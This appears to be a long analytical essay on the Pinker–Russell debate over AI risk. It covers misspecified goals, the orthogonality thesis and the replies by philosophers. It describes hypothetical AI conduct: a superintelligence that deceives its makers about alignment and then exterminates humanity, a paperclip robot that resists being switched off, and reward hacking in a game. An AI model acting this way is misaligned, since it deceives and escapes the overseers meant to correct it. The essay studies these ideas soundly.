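Pinker described the fear accurately and gave other examples besides the paperclips, adding, "I am not making these up." In one, an AI floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a set level. In another, people ask for as much human happiness as possible, and the machine puts everyone on a dopamine drip or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. In a third, a machine that has learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. This last case is a little different because the machine has learned the wrong thing from its examples, rather than being given a badly worded goal.

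He called the scenarios self-refuting because each of them needs two unlikely combinations:

- The designers are gifted enough to build an all-knowing and all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works.
- The AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

Pinker argues that the Midas stories are implausible because anyone with the skill to build such a machine would also have the sense to test it, and a machine that powerful would have the sense not to misread its instructions. "Self-refuting" is a strong word for this, since people can be brilliant in one respect and careless in another without contradiction.

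He supported the second half by arguing that engineers could not forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability "is intelligence." On this view, a dam controller that floods a town to hold the water level is not acting intelligently. He said the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means from the context. He wrote that only in a television comedy such as *Get Smart* does a robot respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maître d' over its head, or to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

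Pinker put this more bluntly in a 2019 email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, and that such a machine would be artificial but not at all intelligent. He went further in *Enlightenment Wars*, writing that an AI won't be truly intelligent unless people can understand its workings well enough to make it respect their goals, follow common sense, stay within limits and correct its mistakes.

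By then Pinker was using "intelligent" more broadly than in his first argument, which treated goals as separate from intelligence. Whether he can use both meanings is one of the main points in dispute, since Russell's cancer machine understands its instruction perfectly well.

In 2018, Pinker added the charge that the Midas stories refute themselves. Three years earlier, he had relied on the prediction that AI would not arrive faster than engineers could design precautions, which sufficiently fast progress would undermine. The later charge does not depend on speed in the same way, because it is about what kinds of designer and machine could exist at all.

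### Safety as ordinary engineering

Pinker wrote that once the fantasies are set aside, AI is like any other technology. In his account, engineers develop it in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions, test it before use, and keep adjusting it to improve its performance and safety. In 2015 he had argued that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage" and would need no "rules of robotics" or new moral philosophy to do this, only the common sense that already goes into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars.

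In his 2019 essay, Pinker based this confidence on Wiener's idea that a healthy society works by feedback, in which its members report what is going wrong and its laws, customs and institutions change in response. He accused people who predict technological disaster of ignoring this feedback and treating technology as if it determined the future by itself.

His other example was surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a graduate class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because the only use he could conceive of was government eavesdropping. Rich democracies have long had the means to put a monitored camera in every bar and bedroom and have not done so. Pinker argued that norms and institutions, not technology, account for almost all the variation in freedom of thought between countries and centuries.

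Pinker's comparison between surveillance and AI is looser than he makes it sound. A government that installs cameras gets the surveillance it wanted, and good institutions can stop it from wanting that. Russell worries about people who want something good and get something else.

Pinker's evidence on accidents is more relevant. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated rates of death and mutilation at work, at home and on the roads that would be shocking today. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to introduce many regulations, safety devices and design changes. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have since fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, from their highs in the first half of the century.

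Pinker credits this to a culture of safety, which he thinks now sometimes goes too far. He calls the rule against using a cell phone near a gas pump ludicrous, but also sees it as a sign of how seriously people take even remote dangers. Despite this history, he wrote, those who warn about AI imagine that "one morning engineers will hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

The figures, from Pinker's chapter on safety in *Enlightenment Now*, are good evidence that societies learn from accidents. But much of that learning came after people had died, in accidents that were frequent enough to measure and small enough for society to survive. The figures are weaker evidence about a machine whose first serious failure might be irreversible, which is the case that worried Wiener.

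Pinker and Elon Musk also argued publicly over whether AI belongs with cars and table saws. According to Morris (2018) in Fortune, Pinker said on a Wired podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see." Musk replied on Twitter that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as a car, with general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". Russell makes a similar distinction when he accepts fixed objectives for machines with a narrow scope of action. Nearly all of Pinker's examples of safe engineering involve such narrow machines.

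### The remark about bridges

Pinker cited Russell himself in support of this view, quoting him as saying that "No one in civil engineering talks about 'building bridges that don't fall down'", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker added that, according to Russell, AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is likewise simply AI. In Pinker's context, the remark is reassuring because it implies that safety is already part of what engineers do, so nobody needs to campaign for it.

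The Popular Science text does not mention where Russell made the remark, but he often made the same point using another field as the example. In his slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he wrote that solving the problem of control "should be an intrinsic part of the field", just as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. He was describing how AI ought to be, and on the last slide he warned that AI researchers may be "running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history", in which case the field would have to change how it defines itself.

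Russell made similar points elsewhere in this period. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reproduces his summary of a lecture with the same title as the slides. In the summary, he promised to argue that the field needs "a fundamental reorientation". In *AI*, the slides for another talk, he discussed the popular comparison between worrying about AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He wrote that a closer comparison would be spending billions to send humanity to Mars without having worked out what people would breathe there.

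Civil engineers don't talk about "bridges that stay up", because their field already counts a collapse as a failure of bridge-building. Russell wanted AI to treat safety the same way and thought it did not yet do so. Pinker misread Russell's comparison as a description of the field as it already was.

Russell had expressed a view very close to Pinker's own of how technology becomes safe. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right", since one or two household robots that cooked the cat would be enough to stop people from buying them. But he also asked whether well-behaved systems would go on behaving themselves as they became more intelligent, or would need better and better statements of human values, and said he did not know.

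Torres's public complaint about Pinker's use of Russell concerned a different passage in *Enlightenment Now*, which lists Russell among the AI experts who are "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres compared this to calling Darwin a creationist. Russell told Torres by email that he had seen the passage and agreed that it was "an incorrect characterization". Torres also accused Pinker of taking quotations from two other writers out of context, but the Salon article does not mention the bridges.

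Pinker answered in the email to Coyne that the quotations from the other two writers were "apt sayings" he had woven into his text without attributing any position to either writer. That defense would not apply to the bridge remark, which he followed with a statement of what Russell "notes", or to the list, which plainly attributes a position. He defended the list separately. He wrote that Russell, in the article at issue, had said that "there are reasons for optimism" and had given five ways in which people would manage the risks, which Pinker took as reasons why the fears were ill-conceived in the first place. He did not respond to Russell's own statement that the book had described him wrongly. Torres was right about the list, because a person can think a danger is manageable and still think it is real.

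Pinker also accused Russell of a "two-step" that he considered common among people who spread fear about AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then point out that it must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," he wrote, adding that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. But that guard protects people from a blade its designers knew about, while Russell's argument is about the things designers leave out because nobody has thought of them.

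## What each man granted in the 2020 conversation

For nearly seventy minutes, Pinker and Russell agreed about most things, and Pinker granted two points on which Russell's argument depends. Then the host, Lucas Perry, asked whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They disagreed at length after that, but both kept making concessions, often in otherwise hostile replies. The Future of Life Institute edited the transcript for style and clarity, so small differences in wording should not carry much weight.

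### What Pinker accepted outright

Russell complained early on that decision theory, statistics and control theory all take an agent's objective as given. Pinker agreed that being intelligent does not give a system any particular goals, "at least not by definition." He cited the philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Pinker took this to mean that reasoning cannot supply the goals it serves. He added that people often mistake von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for a defense of selfishness, although a person's utility can include other people's happiness.

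Pinker then took the thought further than Russell had. He argued that someone who wants to persuade others, and whose interests depend on how they treat him, can't keep insisting that only his own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". Reasoning leads such a person toward something like the Golden Rule. If the same were true of machines, clever ones might arrive at decent goals by themselves. But the argument is about agents who need something from the people they are talking to, so it doesn't cover a machine that could do without human cooperation. Pinker didn't use the argument again when the conversation turned to existential risk.

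They agreed most warmly about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on many examples. Russell said the field would stop making progress unless it brought back older ideas about knowledge and reasoning, and Pinker thought progress had already stopped in some ways. Russell said he just smiled when people told him deep learning systems a thousand times larger would be more intelligent than humans.

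Pinker made his other early concession when they discussed the near-term risks of AI. Russell mentioned an Amazon hiring algorithm that rejected every résumé containing the word "woman's". Pinker first said that a system trained on an unrepresentative sample is not particularly intelligent. He then said that if the aim is to correct past inequities, the problem with a system that repeats them is that "we've given it the wrong goal" rather than a lack of intelligence.

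This example illustrates Russell's account of AI danger on a small scale. The system did what its training rewarded, which wasn't what its makers wanted, and no one had to be an idiot for this to happen. Russell could have used the example again, because Pinker could hardly have called it exotic, but neither man returned to it. The example doesn't show that a wrong goal could cause a catastrophe. People can notice a biased hiring tool and withdraw it, which is how Pinker expects them to deal with bad AI in general.

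Well into the dispute, Pinker also accepted that engineers should look for ways a system could fail. Russell had just argued that a culture of safety consists of this. He compared keeping quiet about AI's failure modes to what the Communist Party committee did at Chernobyl, where it kept saying that nothing bad was happening. Pinker replied, "Obviously, I'm in favor of the safety mindset of engineering," by which he meant testing a system before using it and trying to anticipate its failures. He objected to Russell's examples, which he thought were too far-fetched to be part of that work.

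### What Pinker accepted on conditions

Russell suggested that they stop using the word "intelligent" because he thought Pinker was using it to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. He used the term "superoptimizer" instead, for a very powerful machine that optimizes whatever objective it has. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but immediately added that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent."

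Pinker granted that a machine with a wrongly stated goal would do harm if anyone ran it. He disputed what to call such a machine and, more importantly, whether anyone would build it.

Pinker's second conditional concession was about the people who build AI. "Perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community," he said, and perhaps its members do need someone to warn them about the absurdity of building a superoptimizer. The remark may be partly ironic, since he immediately dismissed worries about an AI flooding towns or forcing people into cancer trials as unreasonable. But it is the only time in the conversation he conceded that his trust in engineers might be misplaced, and much of his case depends on that trust.

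The most important of these concessions came near the end, after Russell said that researchers could solve the problem only by leaving the conceptual framework that AI had used for seventy years. Pinker answered, "Well, yes. Certainly," but limited his agreement to the case where AI meant optimizing one generic goal or a short list of them, "like a ranking over possible futures", and people let the machine pursue those goals by any means. He contrasted this with building tools that solve specific problems.

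Russell's objection to the standard model was that it meets the first condition. Pinker had accepted that the danger follows from the premises, so the remaining question was whether those premises describe the machines people will build.

The second condition, about what the machine is free to do, is the one that matters for deciding that. A ranking over possible futures can take account of any number of goals, so it isn't a short list of them, and even a modest tool has such a ranking. A route planner, for example, ranks quick trips above slow ones, but it is safe because it can only suggest routes. Russell also accepts fixed objectives for machines with a narrow scope, so the two men were close to agreeing about tools. They disagreed about whether people would build machines with broad goals and broad powers.

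### What Pinker refused to accept

Pinker did not accept that anyone would give a machine one vague goal and control over the planet's infrastructure without testing it. He thought this was so plainly moronic that engineers did not need a warning. He said that investors were putting money into AI, but not into superoptimizers "with the power to kidnap people." As a compromise, he suggested that perhaps he and Russell agreed that the superoptimizers in the thought experiments were too unintelligent for anyone to put in charge of anything, but Russell did not accept it.

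Pinker also rejected the word "existential". He said that engineers discuss how a system might fail, whereas these scenarios are speculations about how the human species might end, and he didn't want people to treat the two as the same. In his closing statement, he said that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's, but that the word "existential" did not help with "ordinary concerns over safety, which we ought to have."

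A third refusal concerned an example that did not involve computers. Russell borrowed the inventor Danny Hillis's suggestion to think of a corporation as an algorithm that maximizes a badly designed objective, such as a stream of quarterly profits. On this view, the fossil fuel industry has pursued a wrong objective for a century and outwitted the rest of humanity, even though people pointed out the danger early on. Russell called this "an existence proof that the concern is real."

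Pinker rejected the comparison between the fossil fuel industry and a superintelligent machine. He preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy, that fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and that no one has had to pay for the damage. His explanation is better history without the comparison, but it keeps the part that Russell's argument requires, because the companies' objective leaves out damage that nobody pays for.

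### What Russell granted

Russell made concessions more readily, perhaps because his argument didn't depend on the points he gave up. He first agreed with Pinker that no single scale runs from animals through people to superintelligence, but said there doesn't have to be one. Calling one species more intelligent than another is a broad claim, and the ranking can reverse on particular skills. A chimpanzee that has learned what digits are can memorize a twenty-digit number far more easily than a person can, yet chimpanzees don't stand much of a chance against humans. Russell said it was conceivable, though "not necessarily" plausible, that a machine could likewise make better decisions than people in the real world without being better on every measure.

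Russell was also cautious about timing. He said most experts expected superintelligent AI around the middle of the century, with researchers in China expecting it in about twenty years and those in the United States and Europe in about forty. He himself said only that he was reasonably confident it would arrive by the end of the century.

Russell's biggest concession was that, if he were betting on the future, he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get some early warnings. If they couldn't work out how to prevent the danger, they would probably restrict further development, or else find a way to make AI provably safe.

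Russell's reasons for this forecast all depend on people noticing the problem and acting on it, so anyone who quotes the forecast in support of Pinker should include them. Russell said in the same passage that nobody can have that discussion without talking about the failure modes. Pinker's confidence also rests on people correcting their mistakes, but he thinks ordinary engineering will do this, while Russell thinks AI researchers have to change how they design their systems. Russell compared the outcome to the weather, saying that both of them expected tomorrow to be sunny but disagreed about how to make sure of it.

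Finally, Russell agreed with Pinker that some of the scenarios people in the field fear are impossible, and called them "nonphysical". Pinker had repeated that a machine must gain knowledge slowly, and added that it can't foresee people's chaotic reactions. Russell gave the example of a system that predicts a person's life so exactly that it knows what they will say at a given millisecond a hundred years later, which he described as complete nonsense. But he would not conclude from this that no machine could have serious global consequences.

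### The straw men

Each man accused the other of attacking a straw man, and they did not mean quite the same thing by it.

Russell was the first to raise the charge of straw men, accusing Pinker of knocking down one after another. His example was the paperclip machine, which Bostrom had never meant as a forecast. A little later, Russell also called the will to dominate a straw man, saying that he knew of no serious thinker about existential risk who believed that to be the problem.

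Pinker replied that he had taken care to avoid straw men, and he correctly noted that the story of an AI giving people tumors to cure cancer came from Russell's own book. He had also treated the will to dominate more fairly than Russell implied, since he presented it as one of two kinds of scenario and said the other kind, accidental harm from a relentlessly pursued goal, was more common. Russell had the stronger argument about the paperclips.

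When the example changed to a machine told to maximize human happiness, Pinker said that this was the real straw man, because no AI researcher needs a warning against such an absurd project. This did not answer Russell's earlier complaint that Pinker misdescribed the people who worry about AI. Pinker was complaining that those people misdescribe AI and the engineers who build it, and both complaints can be correct.

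A similar misunderstanding arose over competition. Russell had imagined a general, and then a company's chief executive, whose opponent relied on a machine that had anticipated their every move. He wanted to show what better decision-making could do outside a board game. Pinker thought Russell was again assuming that any system smarter than people will compete with them. But in Russell's examples, the machine competed because other people, in an enemy army or a rival company, had set it to do so.

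### One goal or many

They missed each other most often over the number of goals. Russell's claim that any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, if it is right, removes Pinker's main reason for calling the scenarios self-refuting. Russell made the point several times, but most of Pinker's replies were about machines with one goal. The exchanges ran in this order:

| Russell | Pinker |
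|---|---|
| If curing cancer is the machine's only goal, strange things happen, because that is how superoptimizers work. | A superoptimizer with one goal would be a menace, but it would also be unintelligent. |
| Many goals still add up to one ranking of futures, and people will leave things out of it. | Flooding a town or drugging everyone into happiness is too far from a reasonable failure to be part of safety work. |
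| He was not talking about one goal. The number of goals is a red herring. | The scare stories all involve a system with a single goal. |
| Nobody knows how to get close to the true human ranking, and the examples show that simple proposals fail. | That is an excellent argument against a machine with the single goal of human happiness, but nobody needs the warning. |
| The number of goals is a red herring. If the right goal is so easy to state, Pinker should write it out in his next paper. | Russell is right if AI means optimizing generic goals by any means. |

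Pinker was right that the frightening stories involve a single goal, and Russell never gave him a different kind of story. Russell's example of the color of the sky shows how a list of goals can be incomplete, but not how a machine with a thousand sensible goals would come to do something terrible.

Russell's challenge to write out the correct objective was also unlikely to move Pinker, who doesn't think anyone should build a machine that needs one. The designers of a toaster, for example, never had to write down everything people value. Pinker could have made this point directly, and the two might then have discussed how much a machine can do before its designers need to worry about what they have left out. He came closest when he brought up tools for specific problems (last row of the table), but he then turned to why machines would not be as powerful as the stories assume, and the conversation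 moved to that subject.

Russell said it was hard to disagree with Pinker about focusing on reasonable risks, then described an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun had told him that people would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system an incorrect objective and deploy it around the world. Russell asked about the objective of getting users to click. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years earlier, and when Russell asked why, he said that it had been the incorrect objective. The example did not depend on a superoptimizer or any future technology. Perry then closed the episode, so Pinker never replied to it.

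### Pinker's statements since 2020

Pinker has written and spoken about AI risk many times since, but how far he accepts Russell's argument has hardly changed. He describes the argument more accurately than he did in 2018 but still finds its catastrophes preposterous. In the statements below, he doesn't repeat the suggestion that he might have overestimated engineers' common sense.

In the 2020 podcast, Pinker mentioned the orthogonality thesis by name, called it a fancy way of referring to Hume's distinction, and used it in his own argument. In 2022 he debated the future of AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Readers discussed the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI risk. One reader objected to a line about "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination",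 and readers wondered whether Pinker had ever come across the field's basic ideas, including the orthogonality thesis.

Pinker's tone was harsher in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted in March 2023 under the title *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He wrote that discussions of AI as an existential threat had become "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He complained that people in these discussions start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, because each added assumption makes the whole less likely. It is a weaker objection to the claim he had accepted in 2020, which was about what would happen if people built a certain kind of machine.

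The writer Richard Hanania also published an email exchange with Pinker in 2023, prompted by Hanania's article about diminishing returns to intelligence. He said the emails helped shape his own view of AI. In them, Hanania suggested that arguments over the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, had led people to picture intelligence as a single scale for all species and machines. Russell had already dropped the idea of a single scale in the 2020 conversation, but he kept his argument about AI risk.

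In December 2023 the Harvard Gazette, the university's news site, asked several Harvard scholars to choose a word of the year. In the resulting article, *One way of putting it*, Pinker chose "alignment". He wrote that the term refers to concerns about whether AI systems have the same goals as humans, and that it comes from a fear that future systems will be agents with their own goals instead of tools. He described two ways this could happen. Engineers might think an AI so smart that they could just give it a goal, such as eliminating cancer, and leave it to work out the means, or the systems might "megalomaniacally" adopt goals of their own.

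The first of these is a good short statement of the King Midas problem. It improves on Pinker's earlier versions by giving the designers a motive that a sensible person might share, which is that the machine seems clever enough to trust. In 2018 the designers had to be foolish. But Pinker was explaining a word, and he attributed the fear of catastrophe to "some worriers" without saying that he shared it. His second possibility only repeats the old story about power, and it leaves out the machine that learns an unintended goal during training without any megalomania.

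LessWrong members discussed Pinker's entry on alignment in *Alignment is one of six words of the year*. One commenter praised his lucid definition but thought he had publicly committed himself to optimism about AI without having really thought about it. The commenter also doubted Pinker's closing remark, which linked the milder, everyday sense of alignment to the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

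### Tools, not agents

In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, apparently recorded at around the same time, Pinker said more about what he would accept. The podcast host Joseph Walker published it as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch holds that a machine with fully general intelligence would be a person with rights, and that forcing it to work for people would be slavery. He thought the most likely route to an AI disaster was a slave revolt.

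Pinker again argued that goals are separate from intelligence, and asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't also be obedient, because no one knows in advance what knowledge a problem will require. A machine built in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker granted that a creative machine might need unlimited access to knowledge, but did not see why it would need unlimited freedom in its goals. He thought people would be "best off building AIs as tools rather than as agents or rivals."

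This is the condition he set in 2020, now stated as advice, and people may not follow it. Walker asked him whether we should worry about the most incompetent developers, or those who cut corners to win a race, instead of the typical ones. Pinker said that building sophisticated systems takes large networks of people, who work under the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. He was less sure about malicious users, such as someone who engineers a virus with the help of AI, and said that nobody knows whether the defenders will outsmart them.

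Pinker repeated that safety is part of what engineering means. Nobody has one team design a bicycle tire that holds air and another design one that doesn't burst, he argued, and likewise every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. He was not seriously worried about an AI that cures cancer by exterminating humanity.

Pinker also said that the real safety problems will become apparent as people develop particular systems and see the harm they do, and that many of these harms "probably can't be anticipated until they're actually built." This fits less well with his case, because it more or less agrees with Russell's second premise, that people can't list in advance everything that matters. Pinker was relying on the harms being small enough to learn from.

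### The quarrel with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 a different opponent, Scott Alexander, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined six days later, saying that debates reward unfair attacks and are a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". The magazine Quillette introduced the letter by saying that the dangers of AI are real but that doomerism may be counterproductive.

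The letter also repeated Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needed only the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He reviewed the doubts Pinker expressed about AI's progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and pointed out that models had since overcome the failures Pinker mentioned. This is a strong reply to Pinker's forecasts. Russell's smile at the idea of scaling up deep learning could be counted as a similar mistake, but neither mistake affects what the two men agreed about goals.

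Pinker's next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), was published on 23 November and opens with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, gives the world cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and covers the land with factories and solar panels. It then kills everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker's old joke about designers who forget to mention human safety doesn't fit this machine very well, because it doesn't blunder by taking instructions too literally. It has more in common with the dam builder in Hawking's remark about the anthill.

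Alexander and Pinker may be closer on policy than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) told them that they agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. On the same day, 27 November, Pinker was the guest on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. The first question in its description is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and Pinker and Russell had both answered no to that in 2020.

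## Whether a machine with a wrong goal would count as intelligent

Pinker called the superoptimizer unintelligent but did not dispute that it would be a menace. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell accepted that "there isn't an issue" if "intelligent" means well behaved, but he asked how anyone would create a well-behaved machine.

If "intelligent" describes only machines with sensible goals, then a machine that plans better than any human in pursuit of a terrible goal would need another name, but it would be just as dangerous. Pinker's claim matters only if it is also a claim about how minds work, that the ability to do such damage would also lead a machine to recognize that it shouldn't.

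### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

The dispute conflates understanding what someone meant, being motivated to do it, and being competent to achieve whatever one is motivated to do. People often have some of these without the others. A lawyer who hunts for a loophole in a contract clause understands what the other side meant by it and is competent enough to exploit its wording, but has no motivation to honor the intention. A devoted but clumsy assistant has the understanding and the motivation without the competence.

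The comic robot in Pinker's example misreads "Grab the waiter" because it lacks understanding. Russell's cancer machine doesn't lack understanding, and it may know that its makers would be appalled.

Russell drew this distinction in his 2019 magazine article, in answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that any program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine might well understand those problems but would give them no weight if its goals omitted whatever they damaged, because they would be "none of its concern." He also gave the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The example illustrates well how competence can grow without new goals, but it is less informative about understanding, because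 a car can drive well without knowing why its passenger wants to go anywhere.

Understanding people makes a machine behave better if its objective is to satisfy their preferences, as Russell proposes. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* describes a robot that has been told to make paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A robot built on Russell's plan takes the lunge as evidence that it is doing something its owner doesn't want, and lets itself be switched off. A robot that understood its owner equally well but had a fixed objective of making paperclips would treat the lunge as an obstacle.

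### Whether Pinker contradicts himself

In his 2019 essay, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal, and called the goals themselves "extraneous to the intelligence." Hume held the same view. By this definition, a machine that worked out how to turn the planet into paperclips would be extremely intelligent. But later in the essay, Pinker counted balancing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions as intelligence itself, and by that standard the paperclip machine would be very unintelligent.

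The two passages seem to conflict. If intelligence doesn't come with any goal, it doesn't come with the goal of leaving people unharmed, so a machine can lack that goal without being stupid.

The two passages are consistent if the second is about goals the machine already has. Suppose designers give a dam controller the goals of holding the water at a set level and keeping a town dry. These goals come from outside, as Hume requires. If the controller floods the town to hold the level when it could have found a better balance, it has served its own goals badly and can fairly be called stupid. Similarly, if a machine's goal is to do what its user means, working out the meaning is a means to that end, and Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find such means.

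Read this way, Pinker's claim is that more intelligence makes a machine safer provided it has all the goals people want it to have, or has the goal of doing what they mean. Russell could agree, since a machine with that second goal is close to the one he wants to build. But however intelligent a machine is, it cannot balance a goal it doesn't have against the others. If the designers never gave the controller the goal of keeping the town dry, flooding the town is not a mistake under the goals it was given. Intelligence also doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get. For example, making a route planner better at finding routes doesn't help it estimate what a passenger's time is worth, unless it is also designed to find that out.

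Pinker may also have been using "intelligent" to mean well designed. He told Russell that no human artifact pursues a single goal regardless of other effects. In this sense, an intelligent product is one that works well for its users, and a machine that causes great destruction in pursuit of one goal is unintelligent only by the standard of what engineers make and customers accept. On either reading, Pinker's argument depends on engineers supplying the right goals.

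### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Russell accused Pinker of changing the meaning of "intelligent" in a way that makes the danger disappear. Two philosophers have accused the other side of changing it in a way that makes the danger appear. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard argument for existential risk from AI to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
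2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's fuller version allows for some exceptions, claims only that the pairings are possible in principle, and is about final goals, meaning those that an agent pursues for their own sake.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and higher levels of it, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal the agent already has. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises, so Müller and Cannon tried using each meaning throughout.

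If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better things to do. A machine that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to realize this too.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, it is doubtful that people would lose control of the machine. Programs that play Go already beat every human and threaten nobody, because they process nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. In Müller and Cannon's comparison, it would have to think like a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle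 to win the war, rather than like a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI suppose the program could conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but could not conclude that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

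Their argument is stronger than Pinker's because it doesn't make the dangerous machine stupid by definition. They ask why a mind broad enough to threaten everyone would be narrow in this one respect. They also grant more than Pinker does, accepting that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. They say they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

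### Why a machine might keep a bad goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but it could judge whether another goal would be better only by the standard of its present one. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always keep the goal it has.

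He applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo+++. The program can entertain the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal, but it rejects the thought as false because, by its own measure, only games of Go have any utility. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The line is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, because the program can think any of these thoughts but acts only on those that bear on winning.

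An AI may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy a paperclip maximizer, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The more powerful AI also promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximizer agrees. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment. In the weak version, each pairing is possible in some environment. The weak version is enough to refute the claim that a machine with a terrible goal is unintelligent by definition,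 because that claim is false if even one intelligent machine with such a goal is possible. It doesn't show that engineers are likely to build one.

Häggström allows one exception, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. The paperclip maximizer would probably drop its goal if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He is skeptical, but concedes that his own reply is a little circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

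The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks even these three conditions might not be enough. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow it. Some philosophers hold that moral judgments always motivate the people who make them. Most of them don't deny that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. Their theory likewise allows for a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, and Dung does not find it comforting that they would call the machine insincere.

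Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Dung suggests that people may not revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and air, but this isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers at least override the drive for food. His argument that machines may differ from people is stronger. Engineers using reinforcement learning can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a video game score that it runs up by circling forever instead of playing properly. He leaves open whether they could use just any reward to train the skills needed for a wide range of real-world tasks.

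The dilemma is also a weaker objection to Russell than to the argument that Müller and Cannon reconstructed. His premises require a machine that can find harmful trade-offs across a wide range of actions, not one that surpasses people at everything, including ethics. Müller and Cannon can still ask him how a machine could look beyond its task for ways to reach a goal without also coming to question the goal.

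### Mitchell's objection

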